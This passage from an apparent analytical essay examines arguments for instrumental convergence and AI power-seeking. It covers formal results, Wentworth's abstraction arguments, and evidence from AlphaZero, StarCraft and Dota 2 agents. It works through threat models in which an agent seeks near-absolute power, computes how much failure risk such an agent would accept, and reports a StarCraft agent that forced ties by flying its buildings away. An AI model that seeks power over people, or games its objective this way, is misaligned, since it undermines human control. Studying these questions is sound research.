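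Whether the reader is right depends on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. Suppose an agent can turn a dial one notch in either direction by hand, or ten notches in either direction with a lever. Each method offers two final positions. If the value of every position is a separate random draw, the lever is no more likely than the hand to reach the best of the four. But if value rises steadily in one direction, every agent prefers the lever, whichever direction that is. An agent that wants the dial to stay near its present position would rather turn it by hand.

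Independence is therefore a substantial assumption about goals, though it looks neutral. It implies that how much an agent likes a world with a million paperclips is no evidence of how much it likes a world with a million and one. Other readers of the draft objected that real agents should value similar worlds similarly. That is surely right for most goals anyone would give a machine, and it makes resources that increase an agent's effect on the world look more useful than they do in Gallow's model.

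It also undermines arguing for convergence from complete ignorance, because a defender now has to say what kind of structure goals have. One reader of the draft went further and called the notion of "most goals" arbitrary at best. This reader thought the only non-arbitrary distribution was the one produced by the training methods developers actually use. Tarsney draws a milder conclusion from his incompleteness result, that predicting a choice can require fairly substantive information about where an agent's utilities come from. He doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals.

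### From useful to pursued to catastrophic

Even if resources would help with most goals, most agents might still not go and get them. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, names the two parts of Bostrom's thesis separately and adds a third claim:

- Goal Realization: there are things that would make success more likely for a wide range of goals and situations.
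- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even Goal Realization needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that two leading accounts don't support the frightening conclusions. Tarsney's framework largely avoids this problem, because he asks which branch an agent would choose and never has to define promotion separately.

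Thorstad tests the step to Goal Pursuit using himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Assuming he could get away with it rules out the risk of prison as an explanation. A means can serve many of an agent's goals and still be a bad choice given all its goals.

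The example blocks the inference for robbery, but not for every way of getting money. It also depends on his having scruples, and an agent that only wanted paperclips would have none. Even for that agent, the inference can fail if the means is too hard to achieve. Gallow says that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Premise 3 has to fill this gap between a means being useful and an agent pursuing it.

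Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that "a cost is something you don't want", so a claim about an agent's costs is partly a claim about its desires, which are supposed to be unknown. He is right about costs such as boredom or guilt. But greater ability can reduce the time and materials a task takes, whatever the agent wants, so the reply still has some merit.

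Scruples pose a different problem for the formal results. If an agent can dislike power-seeking itself, apart from its results, no means is absolutely convergent, because a strong enough dislike can outweigh any gain. Tarsney thinks weaker forms of convergence might survive. An observer who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike power-seeking than to like it, so the two possibilities may cancel out. This argument applies better to a randomly generated agent than to one trained to have scruples.

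Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires much more than Goal Pursuit, because it is about how far an agent would go. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which may want power without wanting to destroy all their competitors, since they may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either.

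### Agents within reach of near-absolute power

The amount of power available also affects how much the formal results can predict. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent with absolute power can choose its favourite outcome, so no other situation can be better for it, whatever its goal is. There is no need to compare different kinds of advantage, because absolute power includes them all. Real agents will probably never have it, but the value of an option set changes smoothly as the set changes, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

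How much an agent would risk for such power depends on how well it expects to do without it. Suppose its favourite outcome has utility 1, near-absolute power would give it that outcome with probability 0.99, and a failed attempt would leave it with 0. An agent that expects a utility of 0.2 without seeking power should accept a risk of failure of up to about 80%, while one that expects 0.95 should accept only about 4%. These figures assume that nothing else about the attempt matters to the agent.

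Tarsney infers that convergence is most informative about agents with superhuman abilities and a good chance of near-absolute power. It may reveal relatively little about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people don't come close to absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and can rule out a quiet private life. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* likewise argues that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many different ways.

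A person can have power in this sense without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but any of them could change the order just by asking, because the others would defer. Each therefore has absolute power over the toppings. If they wanted different pizzas and refused to defer, one friend could be sure of getting her choice only if the others couldn't block it.

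## Resources as a summary of the state for distant planning

The agents in Tarsney's proofs already know their whole option set. A real planner has to search through possible courses of action to find out what it can bring about, and the number of these grows very quickly the further ahead it looks. A planner that can't examine the distant future in detail may still be able to judge its prospects by what it owns, which is another reason to expect resources to matter.

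### The cost of looking ahead

Suppose a planner has ten choices at every step and wants to look twelve steps ahead. It faces 10¹² sequences of actions. If it sets one target for the end of the fourth step and another for the end of the eighth, it has three separate four-step problems, with only 3 × 10⁴ = 30,000 sequences in total. This reduction is so large that targets can help even when good ones are hard to find. A planner that tried a thousand pairs of targets before finding a good one would examine about 30 million sequences, still about 33,000 times fewer than 10¹².

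A target helps only if reaching it is enough for the rest of the plan to work. A driver who splits a long trip into three legs might set herself the target "reach Lyon by noon". She may get there fastest by skipping the petrol station, but then she arrives with an empty tank. "Lyon by noon with at least 20 litres of fuel" is a better target because the later legs depend on fuel. The target can leave out which lane she was in when she entered the city, since that doesn't affect the later legs.

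A planner that is unsure how much fuel it will need can keep several versions of each target and solve the next leg from every one of them. With K versions of each target, it examines 10⁴ sequences for the first leg and K × 10⁴ for each of the other two, which makes

(1 + 2K) × 10⁴ sequences.

For a hundred fuel levels, that is about two million sequences. But if every detail matters, the planner must treat the result of each four-step sequence as a separate situation. There are then 10⁴ versions of the first target and 10⁸ of the second, and the last leg alone takes 10⁸ × 10⁴ = 10¹² sequences, so splitting up the plan saves nothing. Splitting helps only when a short description of the situation at each target covers everything the rest of the plan depends on.

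### What reaches the distant future

The researcher John Wentworth argued in 2020 that resources provide such a description. His argument belongs to a longer project on abstraction, which *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to a 2023 critique of the project, surveys. It has four steps:

1. Things far away from some part of the world, X, depend on X only through a summary, f(X). The pull of a distant star depends on its mass and position, but not on how the plasma inside it is churning.
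2. An agent whose goal has nothing to do with X or its immediate surroundings therefore has reason to care about f(X), but not about the other details of X.
3. The same holds for distance in time. What an agent can do in the far future depends mainly on the resources it acquires, and very little on its other choices today.
4. Agents with different distant goals therefore have reason to control the same summary, and will compete for it.

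The third step is the earlier point about long strategy games, where the present layout of units and buildings has little effect on what a player can do much later. Wentworth's example is StarCraft, in which players gather resources, build bases and fight. Rearranging a base or replacing lost units isn't free, but the lasting effect is just that the player has fewer resources. (Whether programs trained to play StarCraft behave as if they had noticed this is a separate question.)

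The second step doesn't cover agents with nearby goals, such as a player who wants a handsome base and so cares exactly where the buildings stand. There is also a gap before the fourth step, because two agents can care about the same quantity without wanting the same amount of it. Two people who share an office both care about its temperature, but one may want 18 degrees and the other 24. Wentworth's argument identifies which quantities matter to distant plans, but the claim that having more of them is better for most goals still has to come from Premise 2. Agents also compete only if one agent's share reduces another's, as with ore but not with information.

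If the argument is right, a planner of this kind would overlook whatever its summary of the state leaves out. For example, an agent might own the same things in two futures, but people flourish in one and have died out in the other. Unless the agent's goal involves people, or people affect what the agent can do, both futures have the same summary and the agent has no reason to prefer one over the other.

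### A hundred ore, or forty and a building

Suppose a building in a game like StarCraft costs 60 ore and returns 45 when demolished. Base A has 100 ore. Base B has 40 ore and one of these buildings. If the fighting moves elsewhere and the building is no longer useful, B's owner demolishes it and has 85 ore. In the long run, the two bases differ by 15 ore.

If a later plan does need the building, A's owner can pay 60 ore for one and end up exactly where B's owner already is. So whatever the player's later goal is, B is at least as good as 85 ore, because B can be turned into 85 ore, and no better than 100 ore, because 100 ore can be turned into B:

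85 ore ≤ B ≤ 100 ore.

A planner that records B as "85 ore" therefore undervalues it by at most 15 ore, the amount lost by putting up a building and taking it down again. A planner needs to remember less about a decision when reversing it uses fewer resources.

This depends on the refund. Without it, the lower bound drops from 85 to 40. B is then worth 100 ore to a player who needs the building but only 40 to one who doesn't. No single amount of ore describes B well for both players, so the planner has to record ore and buildings separately.

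The players also need enough time to turn one base into the other. Suppose the refund is available, but building or demolishing anything takes two minutes and the game ends in one. A is then better if the final score counts ore, and B is better if it counts buildings. The positions of units matter too, because units can't cross the map in a minute.

An imminent attack can make the summary fail even over a long horizon. Suppose the building is a gun turret and the enemy will arrive in thirty seconds. A's owner has no time to build a turret and loses everything. B's owner survives with the turret and 40 ore, and is still ahead an hour later. A looked better at the start only because the summary counted ore and left out the turret.

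Very long horizons cause the opposite problem, because differences in resources can become negligible too. The firewood robot's future is worth 3/(1 − γ) if it starts with the saw and 3γ/(1 − γ) if it has to fetch it. The difference is always three bundles of wood, which is three out of 30 at γ = 0.9 but three out of 3,000 at γ = 0.999. More generally, if an agent in a finite MDP can get from any state to any other, its best achievable long-run average reward doesn't depend on where it starts. Resources therefore summarize the state best at middle distances, where positions no longer matter but stocks still do, and they work at longer distances only if they are hard to replace.

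### Grouping states by what they lead to

A state abstraction treats different states as the same when their differences don't matter for the purpose at hand. For Wentworth's argument, the purpose is to plan for a distant time T. Let O(s) be the set of lotteries over outcomes at T that an agent can bring about from state s. The abstraction φ then groups states by the rule

φ(s) = φ(s′) exactly when O(s) = O(s′).

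If an agent cares only about the outcome at T, the value of a state s to it is the highest expected utility of any option in O(s). States in the same group have the same option set, so every such agent values them equally. If two option sets differ, some possible goal can be achieved better from one than from the other, by the reasoning behind Tarsney's first proposition. Any coarser grouping would therefore combine states that differ in value for some distant goal.

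Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn policies from rewards, have studied state abstractions, which group states together, for decades. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman describe five kinds, drawing on a paper they published in 2006. They also report whether an agent that plans using only the groups can still find a policy that is optimal in the full model.

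| What the grouping preserves | Is the resulting plan optimal? |
|---|---|
| each action's reward and next-step probabilities | yes |
| each action's value under every policy | yes |
| each action's value if the agent acts optimally afterwards | yes |
| the best action and its value | yes |
| the best action only | not always |

Bisimulation, in the top row, is the strictest kind. According to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states are bisimilar when every action gives the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same groups of states with the same probabilities. In an example from *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019), a robot can treat two rooms full of dishes as the same if the dishes are in the same places and equally dirty, even if the wallpaper is different.

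Grouping states by their distant option sets preserves the best attainable value for every distant goal, but not the best action. Suppose one unit is a day's march north of a bridge and another is a day's march south of it. Both could be anywhere on the map by next month, so the two positions belong in the same group. But to reach the bridge, the first unit must march south and the second north. The grouping therefore matches none of the five standard kinds, which all preserve the best action but are defined for one reward function at a time. A planner can use the grouping to choose which position to aim for, but needs a more detailed description to choose its next move.

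*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) considers a version of bisimulation closer to Wentworth's idea. This version compares states by the results of multi-step skills instead of single actions. If "go to the bridge" is a skill, both units end up at the bridge, and their starting positions matter only if one march takes longer or uses more supplies.

An agent with many goals tends to need a longer summary. Walsh and colleagues propose a method for transferring an abstraction from solved tasks to new ones, which keeps any feature that was necessary for at least one of the solved tasks. They tested it on a grid world whose states have four features: horizontal position, vertical position, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. The abstraction had to keep the colour and both coordinates to preserve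 the value of every action. It could drop the colour if it only had to preserve the best action and its value, because the best plan never changes the colour. An abstraction that preserved only the best action kept just the horizontal position, and planning with it produced a worse policy.

Under this rule, the summary has to include a statue's location if even one goal in a thousand depends on it. Agents with very different goals can share a short summary only if most details of the state stop affecting what happens before those goals become relevant.

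In practice, the grouping must also be approximate. As Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017), exact abstractions merge only identical situations, so they don't help when no two situations are the same. Few positions in a real strategy game have exactly the same option set. A useful planner has to treat 85 ore and base B as nearly the same and accept the possible error of 15 ore.

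Resources also shorten a description when their units are interchangeable. Ten trucks, each either free or busy, can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, but a planner that only needs to know how many are free has eleven cases to consider. Zimmerman and Smith (2005), in *Towards Integrated Planning and Scheduling*, used a related idea in automated planning. Their model reasons about resources in the abstract while keeping track of which specific ones could be used, and they report experiments in which it worked well.

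### When one number can't rank the summaries

Wentworth suggests that POWER, which averages how well an optimal agent could do across many reward functions, increases with f(X), because a larger set of long-run options means more power. This is right if one state's option set contains the other's, because the larger set is then at least as good for every distant goal.

Otherwise the order can depend on the mix of goals, as it did for Tarsney's two branches. Suppose a player with ore can build either of two rovers, while a player with gas can build only a balloon. If each machine's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, ore is worth 2/3 on average and gas is worth 1/2. If instead four goals in five give the balloon a value of 1 and the rovers 0, and the remaining goals do the reverse, ore is worth 0.2 on average and gas is worth 0.8. POWER can still rank the two players,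 but the ranking depends partly on the choice of reward functions.

Trade can allow a single number to summarize what a player is able to do. If players can always exchange one unit of gas for two of ore, in either direction, then a player with 60 gas can get 120 ore and do everything that a player with 100 ore can. Each player's options then include those of any player whose holdings have a lower total market value. This is one reason why money is a clear example of a resource. If each exchange loses some value, market value reliably ranks two players only when the difference between their holdings is larger than the loss, much as with the refund on the building.

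### The Telephone Theorem

In 2021 Wentworth published a result that seems to support the first step of his argument. He named it the Telephone Theorem, after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. In a long line the words usually get garbled, but the last player may still have a fair idea of the message's length.

Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the message after n steps, where each message depends only on the one before it. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ measures how much knowing Mₙ reduces uncertainty about M₀. It can't rise as n grows and can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. After many steps, each further step therefore loses very little information about M₀.

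*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives the exact condition for a step to lose nothing. There must be functions of the two neighbouring messages such that

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1,

and each function must capture everything that its message reveals about M₀. The proof uses the probabilities that a listener should assign to the possible original messages after hearing Mₙ.

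For example, imagine a room with a door and a locked box of coins. Every hour there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody opens the door if it is closed, or closes it if it is open. Someone who knew the door's position at the start can guess it correctly 90% of the time after one hour, about 55% after ten hours and 50.6% after twenty. The number of coins stays the same, so someone who knew it at the start still knows it after twenty hours.

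The theorem supports the idea that the distant future depends only on what lasts, but it doesn't show that what lasts has a short description. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* points out that the theorem places no limit on the size of the summary and holds even if no information is ever lost. If every player in the game passed on the exact text, the summary would be the whole message. Wentworth had sometimes cited the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries, which consist of only a few numbers. He has since agreed that this doesn't follow and may not be true in general.

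The experimental evidence is thin and mixed. Wentworth simulated a system of 1,000 randomly connected quantities and measured the correlations among 100 of them. When the connections were fairly strong, a single common factor accounted for about 98.9% of the overall size of those correlations, which is what we would expect if a short summary existed. But each quantity was a linear combination of others plus random noise, and most of the world is much more complicated than that. He and another researcher also tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, but failed. A more local version of the idea worked well in a program that generates images.

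Information can also last without any single thing preserving it exactly. Suppose somebody cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, and then repeats the process with each new piece. Although every cut is slightly off, the average length of the strings stays close to the original, with a typical error no larger than that of a single cut, because the errors partly cancel out. Similarly, a craft known to thousands of people can survive for centuries even if no apprentice learns it perfectly.

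The critics think that the interesting abstractions appear at a finite stage, not in the infinite limit. They suggest looking for plateaus, where the amount of surviving information stays level for a while. Plateaus suit resources better than the theorem's limit does. The firewood robot's saw will rust away eventually, but it will outlast any effect of the weather on the day the robot fetched it.

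Something can last without being useful. The date on a coin, for example, can survive for centuries without affecting what the coin will buy. The theorem also leaves out agents, and a real agent can write down a message that would otherwise be lost or destroy a record that would otherwise survive. The theorem is a reason to look for resources among the things that last, but premise 1 is still needed to establish which of them widen an agent's options.

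### Why the same subgoals recur

Wentworth's argument starts from how the world carries information forward, while *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2022), starts from the tasks that agents face. According to the "no-free-lunch" theorems, all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every conceivable task. For example, an algorithm that does arithmetic correctly gains points on an ordinary test but loses as many on a conceivable test that penalizes correct answers. But real tasks are an uneven sample of the conceivable ones and have subtasks in common, so a method for a common subtask is useful repeatedly. On this view, gathering money is a convergent goal because many tasks include it as a step. tailcalled applies the same idea to techniques, such as multiplying large matrices.

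In a comment on the article, Logan Zoellner argued that the explanation is simplicity. The world has fairly simple patterns, so an algorithm that favours simple explanations can do well even at tasks with no subgoals in common. Zoellner's example was playing Go and factoring large numbers on an abstract computer, where there is nothing to acquire. tailcalled answered that general methods for Go exist because different games share a starting position and recurring patterns. The best methods for factoring are quite different, as one would expect if the two tasks have little in common beyond a need for computing power.

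Tailcalled makes the stronger argument about resources. A preference for simple explanations may help an agent discover that its plans need ore, but it doesn't explain why so many plans need ore. Zoellner's algorithm could master both tasks without gathering anything. However, tailcalled's idea of a subtask covers much more than resources, including techniques that agents can share without competing.

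Many subtasks are common because different plans have the same bottleneck. In a kitchen with five cooks and one oven, a sensible planner reserves the oven first and plans the rest around it, whether the order is for bread, lasagne or a wedding cake. In a kitchen with five ovens and one cook, the same planner would start with the cook's time. The best first step depends much more on the kitchen than on the order. So agents with different goals should converge on whatever resource is scarce in their environment, and that resource can change when the environment does.

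Another explanation of recurring subgoals is called P₂B, short for the deliberately circular maxim "Plan to P₂B Better". If a planner sees no obvious way to reach its goal, it can leave the problem to a planner in a better position, usually its own future self. A lost hiker, for example, might climb a hill because she may be able to see a road from the top. On this account, all the familiar convergent goals are ways of ensuring that more or better planners work towards the current goal. Information gives the future planner a more accurate picture of the world, resources give it more to work with, and survival ensures that it exists.

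P₂B makes sense given how much computation search takes. A planner that leaves the rest of a problem to its future self doesn't have to solve it now, but it needs some way to tell which position would be better for that future self. A short summary of resources can serve that purpose. An agent that only ever improved its position would never reach its goal, so the maxim's proponents add that a planner should act on the goal directly whenever it sees an obvious way to do so.

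One objection is that an optimal policy needs no planning. It could be a table that lists the right action for every state. Such a table can't become better at planning, yet an agent that followed it would still tend to stay alive and gather resources. Defenders of P₂B reply that they count anything that acts like a planner as a planner, including a table. This definition is so broad that it makes the claim nearly true by definition. They partly concede this, but defend the claim as a useful way of framing the subject. The objection does show that resources have a value that P₂B doesn't explain. For example, a saw lets the firewood robot cut three times as much wood without improving its planning.

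## What game-playing programs learn about material and money

Researchers can use games to test the prediction about resources on working programs. A game has exact rules, a clear result and often something to collect, such as chess pieces, minerals or gold. A program can also play millions of games, so researchers can measure its behavior in detail.

### Conditions for a fair test

If a program gets a point for every gold coin it picks up and learns to collect coins, this is no evidence that gold is an instrumental goal, because the program was rewarded for gold directly. A fair test rewards only the final result, such as a win. Training on records of human games causes a similar problem, since the program may gather minerals only because people do.

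Bonuses for resources are sometimes harmless. Let Φ(s) be a bonus for the gold that the agent holds in state s, and suppose each move from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a game of n moves, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted extras add up to

γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If Φ is zero when the game ends, this total is the same however the agent plays, so the bonus doesn't change the best policy. Researchers call this potential-based shaping. It works only if the agent loses the bonus when it spends or loses the gold.

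Acquiring material is a convergent subgoal only if it helps with most goals, and a program that always plays to win can only show that it helps with winning. To test the broader claim, researchers would need to train programs on many different objectives under the same rules and compare what they collect.

Most of the experiments below date from 2017 to 2021. They are out of date as measures of what AI can do, but their rewards and results are still relevant to the argument.

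### Piece values in AlphaZero

Chess players commonly count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A player who wins a rook for a knight and a pawn gains 5 − (3 + 1) = 1. The count ignores where the pieces stand, but a player needs some such summary because nobody can search to the end of the game. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position and 80 moves in a game, there are more than 10¹²³ possible sequences.

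Pieces are resources in the sense used so far, at least within one game. A player keeps a piece from move to move, can give it up for something else, and usually has more moves with it than without it. But free disposal occasionally fails. A king and two knights can't force checkmate against a lone king, but they sometimes can against a king and a pawn. In those positions the defender would be better off without the pawn, because it provides a legal move and so prevents stalemate, a draw that occurs when a player who isn't in check has no legal move.

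AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It trained without human games, and its only reward was the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). For each position, its neural network produces a list of promising moves and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates the result. The program searches ahead and uses v to evaluate the positions where its search stops. Its designers gave it no piece values, so it meets the condition about rewards.

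McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tried to predict v from piece counts alone. For each of many stages of training, they took 100,000 positions from human games and fitted the formula

v ≈ tanh(w · d + b),

where d lists the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and w gives each kind of piece a weight. The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. By 128,000 of the million training steps, the weights had settled close to the conventional piece values. AlphaZero had arrived at roughly the beginner's table from wins and losses alone.

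The researchers then replaced the piece counts with six broader measures from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. Material began to help predict v after about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) began to help at about 32,000 steps.

Before seeing any of these measurements, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik noticed a similar order in games between different stages of the program. He thought the 16,000-step version evaluated material only crudely and lost games through bad exchanges. The 32,000-step version evaluated material well but underestimated attacks, including those in which the 64,000-step version gave up material for long-term gain. The 128,000-step version could sometimes accept such a sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material.

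This order is what one would expect if material were a useful summary for a planner that can't yet judge much else. A simpler explanation is that material is easy to learn, because the network's input shows directly which pieces are on the board, whereas king safety takes several steps to work out. The fitted weights are better evidence than the order that material is useful, since a feature can be easy to learn and still have no bearing on the result.

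McGrath and colleagues trained simple predictors, called probes, to read chess concepts from the network's internal activity. They warn that this method measures correlation, not causation, so the network might be using something that usually accompanies extra material rather than material itself. In well-trained networks, probes for Stockfish's measure of material did worse in the later layers than in the earlier ones. The network may use material as an intermediate step and then discard it, or may encode it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

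### The same pieces under different rules

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained a separate copy of AlphaZero on each of nine chess variants. They estimated piece values for each variant by using a similar formula to predict the results of 10,000 fast games. Their values therefore describe what helped AlphaZero win, while those of McGrath and colleagues describe how its network judged positions. The table gives some of the values in pawns.

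| Rules | Queen | Rook | Bishop | Knight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 9.5 | 5.63 | 3.33 | 3.05 |
| No castling | 9.49 | 5.02 | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 8.96 | 4.76 | 3.13 | 2.95 |
| Pawns can always move two squares | 7.12 | 3.58 | 2.46 | 2.25 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 5.92 | 2.99 | 1.98 | 1.8 |

In the last variant, the other pieces lose between 38% and 47% of their value relative to a pawn, probably because the pawn, the unit of measurement, has become much stronger. AlphaZero's play changed accordingly. It often exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns, which would usually be a bad trade in classical chess.

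How much a piece is worth therefore depends on the environment, and the program had to learn it afresh for each set of rules. But every copy of AlphaZero plays to win by checkmate, and only one variant changes what counts as a win, by also counting stalemate. A test of convergence would need to vary the goal while keeping the rules fixed.

Another variant lets players capture their own pieces. AlphaZero did so in 52.5% of games, and 86.9% of the pieces it gave up were pawns, often to open a line for an attack or an escape route for the king. About 1% were queens, and Tomašev and colleagues explain that most of these captures were unnecessary moves in positions AlphaZero was already winning. Its training included no discount factor, so a slow win was worth as much as a fast one.

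AlphaZero treats material as a means to winning, so it stops protecting even a queen once losing it would not affect the result. Extra money is similarly expendable for an agent that can already guarantee its tea.

### When the aim is to lose

In losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces and must capture whenever they can. The king can be captured like any other piece. A player has to lose even a queen that would nearly decide a game of classical chess. Losing chess is therefore a counterexample to the claim that material helps with every possible goal on a chessboard.

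Even in losing chess, a piece can still help its owner by providing more moves to choose from, including moves that offer pieces the opponent has to take. A player whose last piece is stuck in a corner may have no way to lose it. Researchers could train AlphaZero on losing chess and fit the same formula to measure whether an extra knight helps or hurts on average. None of the nine variants in the 2020 experiment reverses the aim of the game.

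In chess puzzles called selfmates, White has to force Black to checkmate White, while Black tries not to. Although this is roughly the opposite of the normal goal, White usually has a large army in these puzzles, because it takes many pieces to leave an unwilling opponent with only one legal move. An extra queen is therefore useful to White for either goal.

In losing chess, the goal concerns the pieces themselves, so holding them counts directly against success. But the goal in a selfmate concerns the position of White's king, and pieces still help to bring that position about. This suggests a more careful version of premise 2, that a resource tends to help with goals that are about something other than the resource. An agent whose final goal is to own nothing would be an exception, like a player of losing chess.

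### StarCraft II: rewards for the score and for winning

StarCraft II has a more obvious economy than chess. Workers mine minerals and gas, which pay for buildings, soldiers and more workers, and a player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (*StarCraft II*, 2017) trained agents on the full game with one of two rewards. Some agents received only the result: 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Others received the change in the game's built-in score, which adds up a player's unspent resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Mining raises this score, losing units or buildings lowers it, and spending minerals on a new unit leaves it unchanged.

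The opponent was the easiest one built into the game. Even so, no agent learned to win a single match.

Most of the agents that received the score kept their first few workers mining and built nothing else. Their mining was not purely instrumental, because the score made resources part of the final goal. They also gathered resources poorly, since spending some on more workers would have brought in more minerals. In a smaller task that rewarded agents for the minerals and gas they collected in a limited time, only the best agent of one design learned to build more workers. Agents of that design averaged 3,978 points at best, compared with 7,566 for a professional-level player.

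Agents rewarded only for the result of the match had no reason to hoard, but they didn't develop a workable economy either. The most successful of them learned to survive by lifting some of its buildings off the ground and flying them out of reach. The opponent then often failed to destroy everything within the 30-minute limit, so the match ended in a tie.

These agents met the condition about rewards but not premise 4, which requires an agent to plan well enough to see how resources would help it. Their failure to build an economy is therefore weak evidence against the argument. At most, it shows that a useful resource doesn't become a subgoal until the agent can discover what it is useful for.

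Another small task comes closer to a fair test because it rewarded agents only for building marines, a basic kind of soldier, and not for the minerals, workers and barracks they needed to do so. But the agents were too weak to pass it. The best trained agents averaged a score of 6, and a search through untrained networks reached 8, while DeepMind's human tester averaged 138.

*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) describes the opposite mistake, in which an agent trying to raise its score could miss the best moment to attack the enemy base. A reward for winning worked about as well as a hand-designed reward on easy settings, but relatively poorly at a higher difficulty. Researchers therefore had a practical reason to reward an agent for resources, even though this could distract it from winning.

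### What AlphaStar learned from people

AlphaStar, introduced in 2019, avoided the problem of weak play, with a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave it 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting and no reward for minerals. Judged by this reward alone, AlphaStar looks like a good test.

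But the program had a lot of human help. It first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games, and later training penalized it for straying from this imitation. Some versions also got extra rewards for building things in the same order as a human player, or for ending up with similar units and upgrades. A program trained this way would build an economy even if it could never have learned to do so from wins and losses alone.

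A smaller experiment in the same work suggests how much the human games mattered. On its rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the easiest built-in opponent scores 418. A version trained without human data reached only 149, one trained only to imitate human games reached 936, and the full method reached 1,540.

AlphaStar's economy is still some evidence that gathering resources helps a program win. If mining had been a waste of time, training to win would have discouraged it, although the penalty for straying from human play would have limited that effect. A program that wins at this level must use its resources well, because it can't build an army without them. It is unclear whether the reward for winning alone could have taught AlphaStar to gather resources.

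The AlphaStar results also don't show whether a StarCraft program evaluates the distant future mainly by resources, as Wentworth's illustration would suggest. AlphaStar's network predicts the result of the game, so researchers could try to reproduce those predictions from minerals, buildings and positions at different times before the end. If Wentworth is right, positions should matter less the further the game is from its end. The published chart of units that AlphaStar built during training leaves out the workers, so it doesn't show how the economy changed.

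### Gold and long horizons in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy a structure in each other's base. Heroes earn gold and experience, which make them stronger. OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the rewards the program received in training, including 5 for a win, 0.006 for each unit of gold, 0.002 for each point of experience and −1 for a hero's death. Spending gold on items could earn a further 0.0006 per unit.

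At the start of a game, about 833 gold earned a hero as much reward as a win, since each unit of gold earned 0.006 and a win earned 5. (This leaves out discounting, the sharing of rewards between teammates and the subtraction of the other team's rewards.) The programmers reduced every reward except the one for the result as the game went on, multiplying it by 0.6 for every ten minutes, so after half an hour it took about 3,860 gold to match a win.

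OpenAI Five kept its reward for gaining gold even after it spent or lost the gold, so the bonuses didn't cancel out, as they would in potential-based shaping. Its heroes also bought items according to hand-written rules. OpenAI Five is therefore not evidence that a program would discover for itself that gold is worth having or what to buy with it.

Still, the program did more than hoard resources. Early in training, it preferred large fights to building up resources for later, even though it was rewarded for gold. Later it concentrated resources on its strongest heroes and gathered more when it was behind. The final version used up its resources more readily than human players, who tend to save theirs in case a better opportunity comes along.

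Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment without the partial rewards. The program learned much more slowly but could consistently beat a hand-coded opponent. It seemed less effective early in the game and better at coordinating fights near the end. This is closer to a fair test than the main program, and the result is mixed. The reward for winning was enough to teach competent play, but competent play doesn't show how much gold the program collected.

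The horizon matters too, because gold often pays off much later. The researchers measured it in seconds of game time as

H = T/(1 − γ),

where T is the 0.133 seconds between actions. During training, they raised H from 60 to 840 seconds, which raised γ from about 0.9978 to 0.99984. The difference looks tiny, but at H = 60 a reward ten minutes away counts for about 0.005% of an immediate one, while at H = 840 it counts for 49%. With the shorter horizon, gold that would help only ten minutes later was practically worthless to the program apart from its direct reward.

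The researchers took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with various horizons. Agents trained with longer horizons won more games against the starting agent, up to the longest horizon tried, which was between six and twelve minutes, though the gains shrank. A second full program, trained with a horizon of at most 360 seconds, still beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. These results show that looking several minutes ahead helped the program win, but not that it made the program collect more gold.

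### Minecraft: twelve rewards on the way to a diamond

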